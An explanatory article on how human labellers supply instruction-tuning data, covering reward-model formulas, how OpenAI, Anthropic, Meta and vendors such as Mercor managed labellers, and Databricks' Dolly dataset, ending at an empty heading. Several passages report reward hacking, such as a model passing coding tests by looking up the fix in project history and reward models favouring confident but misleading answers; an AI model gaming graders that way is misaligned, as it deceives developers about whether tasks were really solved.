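# Large Human Labelling Workforces for Instruction Tuning

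## What labellers produce and how it trains a model

Developers first train a large language model on a vast body of writing to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). A model with only that training continues text, so it may follow a question with three more questions, as many web pages do. Instruction tuning is the further training that makes the model carry out requests instead. People supply much of the material for it by writing example answers, comparing or rating answers that a model wrote, and building tasks that a computer can grade. Anyone who does this for pay, whether as an employee or a contractor, is a labeller.

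*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the three steps OpenAI used to build its InstructGPT models, which courses on the subject still teach. First, the model learns to imitate answers that people wrote. Then a second model learns to predict which answers people prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning (training by trial and score) pushes the first model towards answers that the second scores highly.

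### From one prompt to several products

In *Lecture 2* of a 2026 course on training language models, Lambert uses the prompt "Explain why the sky is blue in one sentence." Labellers can produce quite different things from it.

| Product | What the labeller does | Where it enters training |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Writes an answer, such as "Air scatters blue sunlight more than red, so blue reaches us from the whole sky" | Imitation |
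| Comparison | Reads two model answers and picks the better one | Fitting a reward model |
| Rating | Scores one answer by itself, say 4 out of 5 | Sometimes a reward model, often only a record kept alongside |
| Rubric | Lists what a good answer must contain and avoid | Reinforcement learning, with an AI judge checking the list |
| Task with tests | Needs another prompt, such as "fix this bug", plus tests that a computer runs | Reinforcement learning |

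In Lambert's comparison, one answer names Rayleigh scattering and explains that the atmosphere scatters short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other attributes the colour to light interacting with "the atmosphere and stuff". The labeller picks the first. On many screens, labellers also rate how much better the chosen answer is, known as preference strength. *Preference Data*, Lambert's chapter in a companion textbook, shows a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale, from Anthropic's early work, with no option for a tie.

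Labellers can rate an answer without comparing it to another. For *HelpSteer* (2023), a public dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, they scored each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. With separate scores, labellers can record that the vague answer about the sky is brief and readable but explains nothing, whereas a comparison combines these qualities into one judgement. Developers can also turn ratings into comparisons by pairing the highest-rated answer to a prompt with a lower-rated one.

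A coding task takes more work to build. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at start-ups and AI labs for the research group Epoch AI in early 2026, say a typical task consists of a software project frozen while some of its tests fail, an instruction to fix the fault, and a grader that runs the tests afterwards. Their interviewees mostly put the price at $200 to $2,000 per task.

### Imitation

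Training on a demonstration raises the probability that the model gives to each token of the labeller's answer. If the answer contains factual errors or padding, training pushes the model towards those too. Developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss, so the model learns to answer prompts rather than write them.

### The reward model and its formula

A reward model is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and an answer. Labellers never supply that number. They supply choices, and a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects the two. It gives each item a positive strength *p* and sets the chance that a judge prefers A to B at *p*<sub>A</sub> / (*p*<sub>A</sub> + *p*<sub>B</sub>). A neural network's output can be negative, so the strength becomes *e* raised to the score *r*:

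$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The curve σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible, which is the same as making this loss small:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

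Suppose the reward model gives the scattering answer 2.0 and the vague answer 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts an 82% chance that a labeller will pick the scattering answer. The loss is 0.20 if the labeller picks that answer and 1.70 if they pick the vague one. The slope of the loss, which determines how strongly training moves the two scores, is 0.18 in the first case and 0.82 in the second. A label that contradicts the current scores therefore has about four and a half times as much effect on them as one that confirms them, even if the labeller chose it by mistake.

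The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to both leaves the result unchanged, so the formula does not measure how good either answer is in absolute terms.

OpenAI's labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, rather than comparing two at a time, and each ranking yields between 6 and 36 pairs. Ouyang and colleagues found that shuffling those pairs into one dataset made the reward model overfit, because pairs from the same ranking overlap so heavily. The model fitted the training pairs too closely and predicted new ones worse. The team instead kept all the pairs from a prompt in a single training example and averaged the loss over them.

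Training at this stage usually ignores preference strength, since the loss depends only on which response won. Meta's Llama 2 team made an exception by subtracting a margin from the score difference in the loss, so that a strong preference required a larger gap between the two scores. According to Lambert, the Llama 3 team removed the margin after finding that it helped less at larger scale.

The formula is widely used, but why it should suit this job is less obvious. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that it was a tool for matching players in games, whereas a preference dataset contains only sparse comparisons among a limited number of answers. Lambert considers it a useful approximation that worked in early systems and stayed in use.

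### Reinforcement learning against a score

In the last step, the model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for demonstrations, 33,000 for rankings, and 31,000 for this last step, which used no human labels. Because the reward model scores answers in place of the labellers, any tendency it learned from their rankings affects training many thousands of times.

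OpenAI's developers put a brake on this. From each score they subtracted a penalty that grows as the model drifts from the version that had only imitated demonstrations:

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{demo}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the answer, π is the probability that the current model gives to that answer, π<sub>demo</sub> is the probability that the imitation-only version gave to it, and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from that version. Without this penalty, the model can learn to give odd answers that the reward model scores highly but people would not like. The last two steps can also alternate, with labellers comparing answers from the newest model and developers fitting a new reward model to those comparisons.

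Rubrics and tests replace the reward model with something more explicit. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, written at the data-labelling company Scale AI, define the reward as the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Each *c* is 1 if an AI judge finds the criterion met and 0 if not, and each *w* is the criterion's weight. In their experiments, an essential criterion had a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3, and avoiding a known pitfall 0.9.

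A rubric for the sky prompt might have two essential items (one sentence only; mentions scattering), one important item (blue scatters more than red) and one pitfall (does not credit the sea's reflection). The total weight is 3.6. The scattering answer meets every item and scores 1.0. The vague answer earns 1.9 out of 3.6, or 0.53, because it is one sentence long and doesn't credit the sea's reflection. The rubric's author, not the judge, is responsible for giving an empty answer more than half marks. Gunjal and colleagues themselves call fixed weights brittle, and they got their best results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall score.

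An automatic test fits the same formula as a rubric with one criterion, which a computer checks.

### Writing answers and judging them

People can tell a good answer from a bad one more easily than they can write a good one, and Lambert calls this a core reason comparisons work so well. A labeller who can't write a decent sonnet may still pick the better of two. But labellers make different kinds of mistakes when judging than when writing.

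A demonstration has to be good because the model copies it. Managers worry about factual errors, low effort, and labellers who submit a chatbot's answer as their own. One researcher told Barber and Denain that making sure contractors are not "just using LLMs" is part of the grunt work.

A comparison only has to identify the better of two answers, so it can teach the reward model something even when both are wrong. But labellers can be swayed by length, neat formatting, a strong opening or agreement with the user. The resulting errors are systematic, and they are harder to spot than a false sentence in a demonstration because each choice looks reasonable on its own. Comparisons also become outdated. They work best on answers from the model being trained or a closely related one, so a late batch may contain answers from a model that the developers have already replaced. Demonstrations mostly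 avoid this problem.

A task graded by tests can be poor training material even if every line of it is correct. If the model always passes or always fails, its attempts all get the same score, so training has no basis for favouring one over another. The grader may also let the model pass without solving the task. Barber and Denain's interviewees ranked this as their top concern, and one gave the example of a model that looked up the fix in the project's later history.

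### Employees, contractors and vendors

A company can ask its own staff to do the work, as Databricks did for its Dolly dataset. It can also hire and train individual contractors itself, or use a vendor that recruits, manages and pays the labellers and delivers the finished data. Some projects combine these approaches, as OpenAI did when it found its roughly 40 InstructGPT contractors through both Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI.

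Vendors can supply very large numbers of labellers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a later NVIDIA dataset, involved more than 6,400 people from 77 countries or regions. Scale AI managed the labellers for general, science and coding prompts, and Translated managed those for multilingual prompts. One start-up founder told Barber and Denain that the big vendors "have the guys". The buyer pays the vendor's margin and agrees on written instructions with the vendor, but the researchers who will use the data may never speak to the people who make it. Lambert reports that some vendors delivered what they had promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action.

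Barber and Denain also heard that AI developers were bringing more of the work in-house to avoid paying a supplier's margin, to keep their training priorities secret, and because their own staff are the experts in some fields, such as AI research.

### What people still supply in 2026

Soon after ChatGPT appeared, about 10,000 good human-written examples could be enough to get a state-of-the-art result. Developers now get most of their demonstrations from strong language models and filter them for quality. Lambert says human data is still needed for new or unfamiliar tasks, such as those in healthcare and law. Start-ups have built a business on that need. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) describes how they pay white-collar professionals to teach AI models their own jobs.

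Human comparisons also remain in use. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) as work done by people the company engages through data work platforms. A year earlier, the company named data-labelling services and paid contractors among its sources for Claude 4, in a passage reproduced in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also lists synthetic data from other AI models and says the training data may include data from employees' use of internal models. None of these documents gives proportions, and Lambert's textbook treats the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models as unknown.

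Automatic tests took over first in mathematics and code, where a computer can check the result. For open-ended work, developers increasingly combine a rubric with an AI judge. *Open Rubric System* (2026) presents this as a way to extend the success seen on checkable tasks to tasks without checkable answers. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites work in which combining test-based and rubric-based rewards worked better than using either alone.

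Gunjal and colleagues compared training with human-written and AI-written rubrics. They trained a small model on about 3,500 health prompts and scored it on 1,000 others against rubrics written by physicians. The model scored 34.8% when trained with human-written rubrics, 35.9% with rubrics an AI wrote using a reference answer, and 32.0% with rubrics an AI wrote without one. It scored 23.9% when trained with an AI judge that gave one overall mark and had no rubric or reference answer. The expert's knowledge therefore seems to matter more than whether a person or an AI writes the rubric, at least for one model in one field.

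### Quality without a correct answer

In *Lecture 8* of the same course, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different AI model. One rhymes tidily and is cheerful throughout. The other is looser and plays on the fish's three-second memory. There is no answer key, so a labeller who prefers the first has not made a mistake.

A reward model nevertheless has to give each poem one number. That number combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste with the effects of the labeller's culture and the screen layout. Economists can justify a single scale of value when a person's preferences meet certain conditions, such as that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Lambert argues that essentially none of these conditions hold here, because preferences drift while people label, change with the framing of the question, and can be circular on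 complex material.

Asking labellers for their reasons helps only partly. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) used a language model to sort labellers' written justifications, and found that 90.1% mentioned factors close to the qualities the project cared about, 5.9% mentioned style, and 1.4% mentioned factors such as agreement with the user. The paper credits its guidance, which told labellers to focus on substance. But a justification includes only what a labeller thought worth writing down after reading that guidance, and labellers may not notice when a tidy layout sways them.

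The labeller is rarely the person who typed the prompt, and has to guess what that person wanted. Someone who asks why the sky is blue may be a physics student or the parent of a four-year-old, and the best answer for one would serve the other poorly. Preferences matter even for code that can be tested. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the tests, while some make better engineering trade-offs than others.

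## How AI labs hired, trained and supervised contractors

Labellers also have to work out what the researchers want. In OpenAI's early experiments with human preferences and language models, labellers and researchers turned out to be looking for different things. The company then changed how it hired, trained and supervised its labellers.

### Copied summaries

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Scale AI supplied the labellers. The researchers gave the company a few lines of instructions and about 100 comparisons they had labelled themselves. For each question, software sent a labeller a text with four candidate outputs and recorded which one the labeller picked.

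Labellers preferred the resulting summaries to ones written by people 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. But the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news.

Labellers preferred copied text partly because they were instructed to penalise inaccuracy but given no instructions about copying, and a copied sentence is usually true. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, 26 and 29 of the copying model's summaries were accurate, against 8 and 19 for a model trained on the human-written summaries. Accuracy doesn't explain why labellers also preferred copied text to summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers mainly checked for copying because it was a quick way to get through the work.

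Such habits were hard to catch because Scale had to return labels quickly for a model that was training on them as they arrived. By the time the company identified a poor worker, some of that person's answers had already been used to train the reward model.

Labellers had no way to raise an alarm. One night a software bug reversed the sign of the reward, so the model began to learn to write what labellers rated worst, which under their instructions was sexually explicit text. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They later suggested giving labellers something like the cord that Toyota's workers pull to stop the production line.

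### Closer supervision

Several of the same researchers returned to Reddit summaries a year later in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). This time they sent out comparisons in large batches instead of a continuous stream, and they dealt with the labellers directly.

The researchers first did many comparisons of summaries themselves. They then hired a few labellers to do the same and discussed disagreements with them before drafting instructions for a larger group, which they recruited through Upwork and two labelling services, Scale and Lionbridge. New recruits went through paid training on a common set of summaries. For some comparisons, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Recruits stayed on if they met minimum standards for speed and agreement with the researchers.

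Labellers worked on a website that OpenAI built for the task. Before seeing the original post, they wrote down what they took each of two summaries to mean, which exposed ambiguities they might have missed if they already knew the story. Then they compared the summaries. OpenAI paid them by the hour rather than per comparison, so they did not earn more by working faster.

OpenAI took 10% to 20% of each labeller's questions from a shared pool, which its researchers used to compare labellers and show them where they disagreed. The researchers also answered questions in a chat room, held office hours, and had occasional one-on-one video calls with labellers about difficult cases. Most batches included comparisons between the same two sources of summaries, so that the researchers could detect drift in the labellers' standards by tracking how often one source won. That rate stayed roughly constant.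 OpenAI kept good labellers for the whole project and fired the weakest.

On the subset of comparisons that researchers had labelled most, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Given the margins of error, the two rates are about the same. In 2019, researchers had agreed with each other far more often than with labellers. The supervision probably helped close that gap, but the team also changed its models and moved to batches, and nobody ran the old and new procedures side by side.

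Agreement also depended heavily on the material, ranging from about 65% for the least proficient labellers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. Researchers agreed with each other about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed, which suggests that much of the disagreement came from unsettled criteria rather than carelessness. Removing the labels of workers with poor agreement rates did not improve the reward model.

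OpenAI added a form of peer review for its next summarisation project, described in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). A second labeller often gave detailed feedback on a piece of work, and the first labeller could respond.

### InstructGPT's forty contractors

InstructGPT had to handle almost any request that a customer might type, including sensitive ones. Ouyang and colleagues therefore wanted labellers who would notice harmful answers and be alert to the preferences of different groups. Their screening test had four parts:

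- Candidates flagged sensitive passages in a set that the researchers had already labelled.
- They ranked several model answers to customers' prompts, and the researchers measured how far these rankings matched their own.
- They answered a few delicate prompts, and the researchers scored each answer from 1 to 7.
- They named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

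The researchers looked for about 75% agreement on the flagging and ranking tasks and an average score of 6 out of 7 on the writing, but they treated these as soft cutoffs and used their judgement to make the final choice. They asked about cultural groups because they could not legally hire by demographic group but wanted a team that could cover many areas between them.

OpenAI deliberately kept its labelling team to about 40 people, since researchers can talk often with a small group that does the work full time. Labellers went through onboarding, received detailed instructions for each task, and asked questions in a shared chat room. The researchers revised the instructions as they found confusing or inconsistent passages. Labellers put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, but reversed that order in the final evaluations.

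Labellers wrote many of the prompts as well as the answers. Few customers were sending instructions to the older models, so the project needed people to invent some. The training prompts divide as follows:

| Stage | Prompts written by labellers | Prompts sent by customers |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Rankings | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 |

Labellers supplied 89% of the prompts for demonstrations but only 20% of those for rankings. They wrote less than the first figure suggests, because a labeller often wrote one instruction with several worked examples, and the researchers built several training items from it by sampling different examples. Half of the demonstrations for labeller-written prompts were also short, at 18 tokens or fewer.

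Labellers on this team agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. OpenAI also hired a separate group from the same vendors. These labellers took no screening test and produced no training data, and they agreed with one another 77.3% of the time. So labellers didn't need screening to agree among themselves. The test selected for agreement with the researchers and care with sensitive material, which these figures don't measure.

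The model might have learned tastes particular to its 40 labellers. But members of the separate group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original labellers did. As a second check, the researchers divided their labellers into five groups, trained a reward model on the choices of four, and tested it on the fifth. They repeated this until each group had been left out once. The reward models predicted the choices of unfamiliar labellers 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the labellers whose choices they had trained on.

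Two labellers on OpenAI's team agreed only about 73% of the time, so a reward model that matched the choices of labellers it had not been trained on 70% of the time did nearly as well as a colleague would. But those labellers came from the same team and had read the same instructions, so the test is good evidence that the model can predict the choices of the next contractor OpenAI might hire, and much weaker evidence that it can predict the public's. Of the 19 labellers who answered a demographic survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three-quarters were under 35. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the group was clearly not representative of the people who would use the models.

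The same 19 people answered questions about the job. All of them found the instructions clear, and six found the work repetitive. Seventeen agreed that the pay was fair, and none disagreed. The survey was voluntary and fewer than half the team replied, so it may have missed the least satisfied workers.

### Anthropic's crowdworkers

Anthropic supervised its labellers much less closely. It recruited most of them on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs that usually pay by the task (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Labellers chatted with a model, saw two answers at each turn, and picked the more helpful and honest one. In separate sessions, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful answer. Anthropic warned them that they might see upsetting content and often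 invited them to switch back to the helpfulness task.

The researchers largely let labellers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They hoped that a varied dataset and the wisdom of the crowd would be as useful as a smaller, more heavily checked dataset.

The researchers did not test labellers for agreement either. About 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data, so the researchers read samples of their conversations and kept working with those whose writing was sophisticated and varied. They hoped that interesting writers would also be good judges. They banned a few people who produced very poor data.

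Anthropic kept in touch with the labellers it selected through a Slack channel and email. The company raised their pay after they pointed out that some models took longer to reply, which reduced the number of tasks they could complete per hour. It also hired people on Upwork, where hourly pay made it easier to encourage careful conversations, but Mechanical Turk was faster and supplied about 80% of the comparisons.

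Labellers and Anthropic's researchers agreed only about 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues called poor. They measured this on about 320 comparisons and suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model was also several points less accurate on it than on the full test set. The figures from all four projects are easier to compare side by side:

| Project | Answers to choose from | Two labellers | Labeller and researcher | Two researchers |
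|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, cheerful continuations | 4 | 38% | 44% | 62% |
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | 4 | 46% | 38% | 61% |
| Stiennon and colleagues, subset with most researcher labels | 2 | – | 77% | 73% |
| Stiennon and colleagues, training data | 2 | 72% | 73% | – |
| Ouyang and colleagues, training labellers | 4 to 9, ranked | 73% | – | – |
| Ouyang and colleagues, separate group | 4 to 9, ranked | 77% | – | – |
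| Bai and colleagues | 2 | – | 63% | – |

Random picking would produce 25% agreement with four answers and 50% with two, so the 2019 percentages look worse than they are. The table uses the figures in Ziegler and colleagues' appendix. Their main text gives 38% and 46% for agreement between researchers and labellers, but the appendix lists those figures for pairs of labellers, so the main text may use figures from the wrong row.

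Anthropic's 63% agreement rate is hard to compare with OpenAI's 77%, because Anthropic's labellers judged open-ended conversations and OpenAI's judged short summaries. Anthropic's largest reward model still agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the labellers did, perhaps because random errors by individuals partly cancel out over so many comparisons. On a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the model picked the better answer 86% of the time, while people in another company's study averaged 75%.

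In its worst mistakes, the reward model confidently scored thorough, sophisticated-sounding but misleading answers above answers that admitted ignorance. Anthropic had told labellers that "lying isn't helpful", but it did not expect them to check many facts, and they often chose answers containing links that didn't work. More labels from people who don't check facts would not remove that error.

### Meta's weekly batches

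For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons, nearly nine times as many as Anthropic had. It used outside vendors for the demonstrations.

Meta collected demonstrations first. Its researchers had millions of examples from other sources but found that many were too similar to each other or of poor quality. They got notably better results from several thousand examples produced by vendors. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose about their training data, quotes a passage saying that a team of "highly skilled content managers" reviewed the work and approved what Meta would use.

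Meta stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540. Its researchers had closely examined 180 examples and were surprised to find that the trained model's answers were often as good as those the labellers wrote by hand, so they moved more of the labelling effort into comparing answers.

Meta collected its preference comparisons in weekly batches. Labellers wrote a prompt, chose between answers from two variants of the model, and recorded how strongly they preferred their choice. As the model improved, Meta gave them answers from newer versions. It held back 1,000 comparisons from each batch for testing. Meta also gave labellers separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety, and trained a separate reward model for each. Labellers therefore didn't have to weigh helpfulness against safety in a single ranking, as OpenAI's contractors did.

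Meta ran six rounds of this process for its next generation of models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta regularly analysed the labels, gave labellers specific feedback, and used harder prompts as the model improved. Some labellers also edited the better of two answers to produce a third that ranked above both. Meta disclosed less about Llama 4. *Decoding Alignment* quotes a line from the Llama 4 documentation about using classifiers to select good prompts and answers, and calls the description vague.

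### The market for professional experts

Labelling companies now recruit heavily among people with professional training. Developers pay them to write rubrics for work that no automatic test can grade, such as financial analysis or advertising copy, at a total cost of billions of dollars, according to the 凤凰网 feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026).

Companies such as Scale AI and Surge AI hired the thousands of people who wrote and rated answers for ChatGPT. Three 19-year-olds founded Mercor, a newer competitor, in 2023 to match overseas engineers with technology companies through interviews conducted by an AI. It changed its business because so many AI developers asked it to find professionals who could produce training data. OpenAI and Anthropic have been customers. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Investors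 valued it at $10 billion in 2025, and by July 2026 it was seeking another $500 million at a valuation of $20 billion, as Nieva (2026) reported in *Empresa de etiquetado de datos con IA, Mercor, busca recaudar 500 mdd*.

Advertised pay varies widely. One recruiter offered copywriters $45 an hour and up. Malone (2026), in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*, reported rates of $100 an hour or more for specialised professionals, and PYMNTS (2026), in *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, reported that recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour. But workers who don't know how many hours they will get can't reliably estimate their income from an hourly rate.

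People who take these jobs often have few better options. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists corporate professionals facing layoffs, writers without enough work, recent graduates with advanced degrees, and full-time employees working extra shifts in the evening.

One worker in the 凤凰网 feature is called Katya, a pseudonym she requested because, like most of the others, she feared retaliation. She had moved from journalism into content marketing and lost her work to ChatGPT. Mercor's AI interviewer, a voice called Melvin, asked her specific questions about her CV. Weeks later the company offered her a job if she signed a contract, passed a background check and installed monitoring software on her computer.

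Katya joined a Slack channel where several hundred people were already at work. They wrote questions that users might ask a chatbot, then the ideal answer to each, then a detailed rubric. Each task took several hours, and other workers reviewed the results. Katya enjoyed the work and thought the pay was good. But nobody told her what the project was for or which company's model she was training, and managers referred to the company only as "the client".

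Two days after Katya started, the project paused, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over. "No warning, no security, nothing," she said, in translation. She had been counting on the money for a deposit on a flat.

Mercor soon offered her another project, rating real conversations between users and a chatbot for things like tone and whether the chatbot followed instructions. The email arrived on a Sunday evening, and an introductory video call was due to start 45 minutes after she signed. She had just lost one job without notice, so she accepted and worked until she had to sleep.

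OpenAI's summarisation labellers had paid training, office hours and researchers who would explain a decision, whereas Katya had a short-notice video call and an anonymous client. It is unclear from her account how typical that is among 30,000 people, and other projects may well be better organised.

### How management affects the labels

Better instructions and regular checks can raise agreement on labels. *BeaverTails* (2023), a public dataset for training models to avoid harmful answers, used 70 full-time labellers. The researchers dealt with them only through a vendor, AIJet Data. They inspected samples from each batch and accepted the batch only if they agreed with at least 90% of the labels. They considered a 100% requirement unrealistic and not commercially viable for the vendor.

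At first, labellers and researchers disagreed about whether an answer had to be correct to count as harmless, and about how a model should discuss subjects such as gun control. The researchers traced this to overly simple categories, and rewriting them raised agreement by about 15%. Over two months, the agreement rate rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. Some of that rise may reflect labellers learning what the inspectors would accept, which would improve the labels if the inspectors' judgments were right.

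The choice of labellers also matters, though there is less evidence for this. Meta found that different vendors and platforms could lead to "markedly different" model performance, but gave no figures. Anthropic tried the general and international pools of workers on Mechanical Turk and found their data considerably worse, based on spot-checks rather than a systematic study.

The argument that the practices workers complain about most lower label quality is based on reasoning rather than measurement. Stiennon and colleagues expected labellers to learn how to weigh competing criteria through practice and feedback. A company that disbands a team after a few days loses that learning, and a labeller who doesn't know what the model is for has to guess what its users will want. Both should make labels worse, but it is unknown by how much.

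*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) lists exhaustion and lack of expertise among the common reasons why well-meaning people produce poor labels. It also presents a mathematical model in which a company offers a contract and the labeller decides how much care to take. A company can use the model to help choose what to pay for and how to monitor the work, but the model doesn't measure what mistakes tired labellers make. Comparing Katya's first and last labels from Sunday night could have helped show this, but nobody did.

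## How Databricks employees wrote the Dolly dataset

In March and April 2023, Databricks, which has thousands of employees and sells business software for data and machine learning, asked its staff to write training data instead of hiring contractors. They wrote about 15,000 demonstrations. The company published these for anyone to use, so outsiders can read the records, including the mistakes.

The employees wrote both the prompts and the answers, so Databricks could train a model to imitate their answers. They did not compare or rate a model's answers, so Databricks had no comparisons to train a reward model on.

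### The licence problem

Databricks released its first Dolly model on 24 March 2023. As Conover, Hayes and colleagues explained in *Hello Dolly* (2023), the company's engineers made it by training GPT-J, a two-year-old model with 6 billion parameters from the research group EleutherAI, for 30 minutes on one machine. When they asked GPT-J for five science fiction books to read next, it produced rambling text about procrastination. Dolly produced a numbered list that included *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* twice.

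The engineers had trained Dolly on data from Alpaca, a Stanford project. An OpenAI model had written Alpaca's answers, and OpenAI's terms barred people from using its output to build competing models. According to Databricks' announcement of its next model, excerpted in Stephen's Lighthouse's *Free Dolly*, people most often asked about Dolly, "can I use this commercially?", and the answer was "probably not!" Other well-known models of the time, such as Vicuna and Koala, had the same problem.

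Databricks therefore needed demonstrations that contained no OpenAI output.

### Twenty prizes and a leaderboard

Qiita's *Free Dolly* (2023), a Japanese translation of the announcement, includes Databricks' account of how it collected the dataset. The company knew that OpenAI had trained InstructGPT on about 13,000 demonstrations with the help of 40 labellers. Databricks had more than 5,000 employees, many of them keen on language models, and hoped they could produce something better. But the employees were busy, so the company needed a way to motivate them.

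Databricks set up a contest in which the top 20 labellers would win a prize, and updated a leaderboard every night. The company had doubted that it would get 10,000 records, but it received more than 15,000 within a week.

Mike Conover, one of Dolly's creators, said in the Latent Space interview *Mapping the future of truly Open Models and Training Dolly for $30* that his team put together Google Forms as quickly as it could. He said Ali Ghodsi, the chief executive, then emailed thousands of employees twice a day, telling them to "do it". Databricks released Dolly 2.0 on 12 April, 19 days after the first version.

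Employees kept their usual jobs and could ignore the emails, unlike the engineers whom Meta reassigned to similar work in 2026. Databricks told employees writing summarisation tasks to avoid anything that would take more than three to five minutes to answer. If every record took five minutes, the dataset would have taken 1,250 hours, or 15 minutes for each of 5,000 employees.

### Tasks and rules

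Databricks took seven task categories from the InstructGPT paper and added a free-form one. It published its instructions for the first seven:

| Category | What the employee wrote | Wikipedia passage? |
|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | A request with many specific constraints, and a piece of writing that met them | No |
| Closed question answering | A question about a passage, and a factually correct answer based on it | Yes |
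| Open question answering | A question that needs general knowledge or at most one search, and the answer | No |
| Summarisation | A short summary of a paragraph | Yes |
| Information extraction | A request for particular facts in a passage, and those facts | Yes |
| Classification | A list of things to sort, and the sorted list | No |
| Brainstorming | A request for ideas, and plenty of them | No |
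| Free-form | Anything else | No |

Employees chose the Wikipedia passages without guidance. The rules barred them from taking information from any other website and from using generative AI to write prompts or answers. An answer pasted from ChatGPT would have recreated the licence problem the project was meant to solve.

Databricks did not describe any check for AI-written text, so the ban on it seems to have depended on people's honesty. Conover noticed that many answers read like an AI assistant's. He thought people had learned from using ChatGPT what a good answer should look like. That is plausible, but if he was right, style alone can't show whether an employee wrote an answer or pasted it.

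Halfway through the project, Databricks gave employees the option of answering questions that colleagues had written. It asked them to choose only questions they could reasonably expect to answer correctly, and to rephrase each question before answering it. Employees who took this option did not have to invent a prompt, and the rephrasing probably made the wording more varied.

Databricks kept its instructions short to encourage people to finish, "possibly at the cost of rigorous compliance", and warned users of the dataset, "Caveat emptor."

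### How many records and how many people

The Dolly dataset has about 15,000 records. An early copy has 15,015, TensorFlow's catalogue lists 15,014, and Hugging Face's *databricks-databricks-dolly-15k* has 15,011. Databricks deleted some faulty records after release, which may explain the small differences. The figure of 13,000 in some accounts is the number of InstructGPT demonstrations that Databricks set out to match.

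The counts of seven and eight categories are both correct. The announcement describes the seven categories that had instructions, while the dataset has eight labels because it includes the free-form category, apparently as "general_qa".

The number of employees who took part is less certain. In the announcement, Databricks credited "more than 5,000" employees with writing the dataset, but its documentation for the data refers only to "thousands". Ghodsi said "close to 5,000 employees across 40 countries" in Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data*. The whole workforce was roughly 5,000 people, so unless almost all of them took part, the figure is probably the number Databricks asked.

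Contributors wrote an average of three records each if there were 5,000 of them, or seven and a half if there were only 2,000. Conover said that a small number of employees wrote a disproportionate share, though he thought the imbalance was smaller than it would have been among volunteers from the internet. The published records have fields for the instruction, passage, answer and category, but not the author, so outsiders can't count the contributors or find out how much the busiest ones wrote.

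For comparison, OpenAI's roughly 40 contractors each answered about 320 training prompts on average. Someone who does hundreds of tasks has time to learn from feedback, and a company has good reason to screen and train them, which few companies would do for someone writing three records.

The bigger workforce brought in people from more places than a team of 40 could. But they all worked at a technology company, and Ghodsi told Tech Brew that they were mostly male, with "very few doctors, very few musicians". He argued that the data could still suit the business uses he intended. That seems reasonable for a model that summarises support tickets, but it is less reassuring for medical questions, which the rules didn't exclude.

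### Good and bad records

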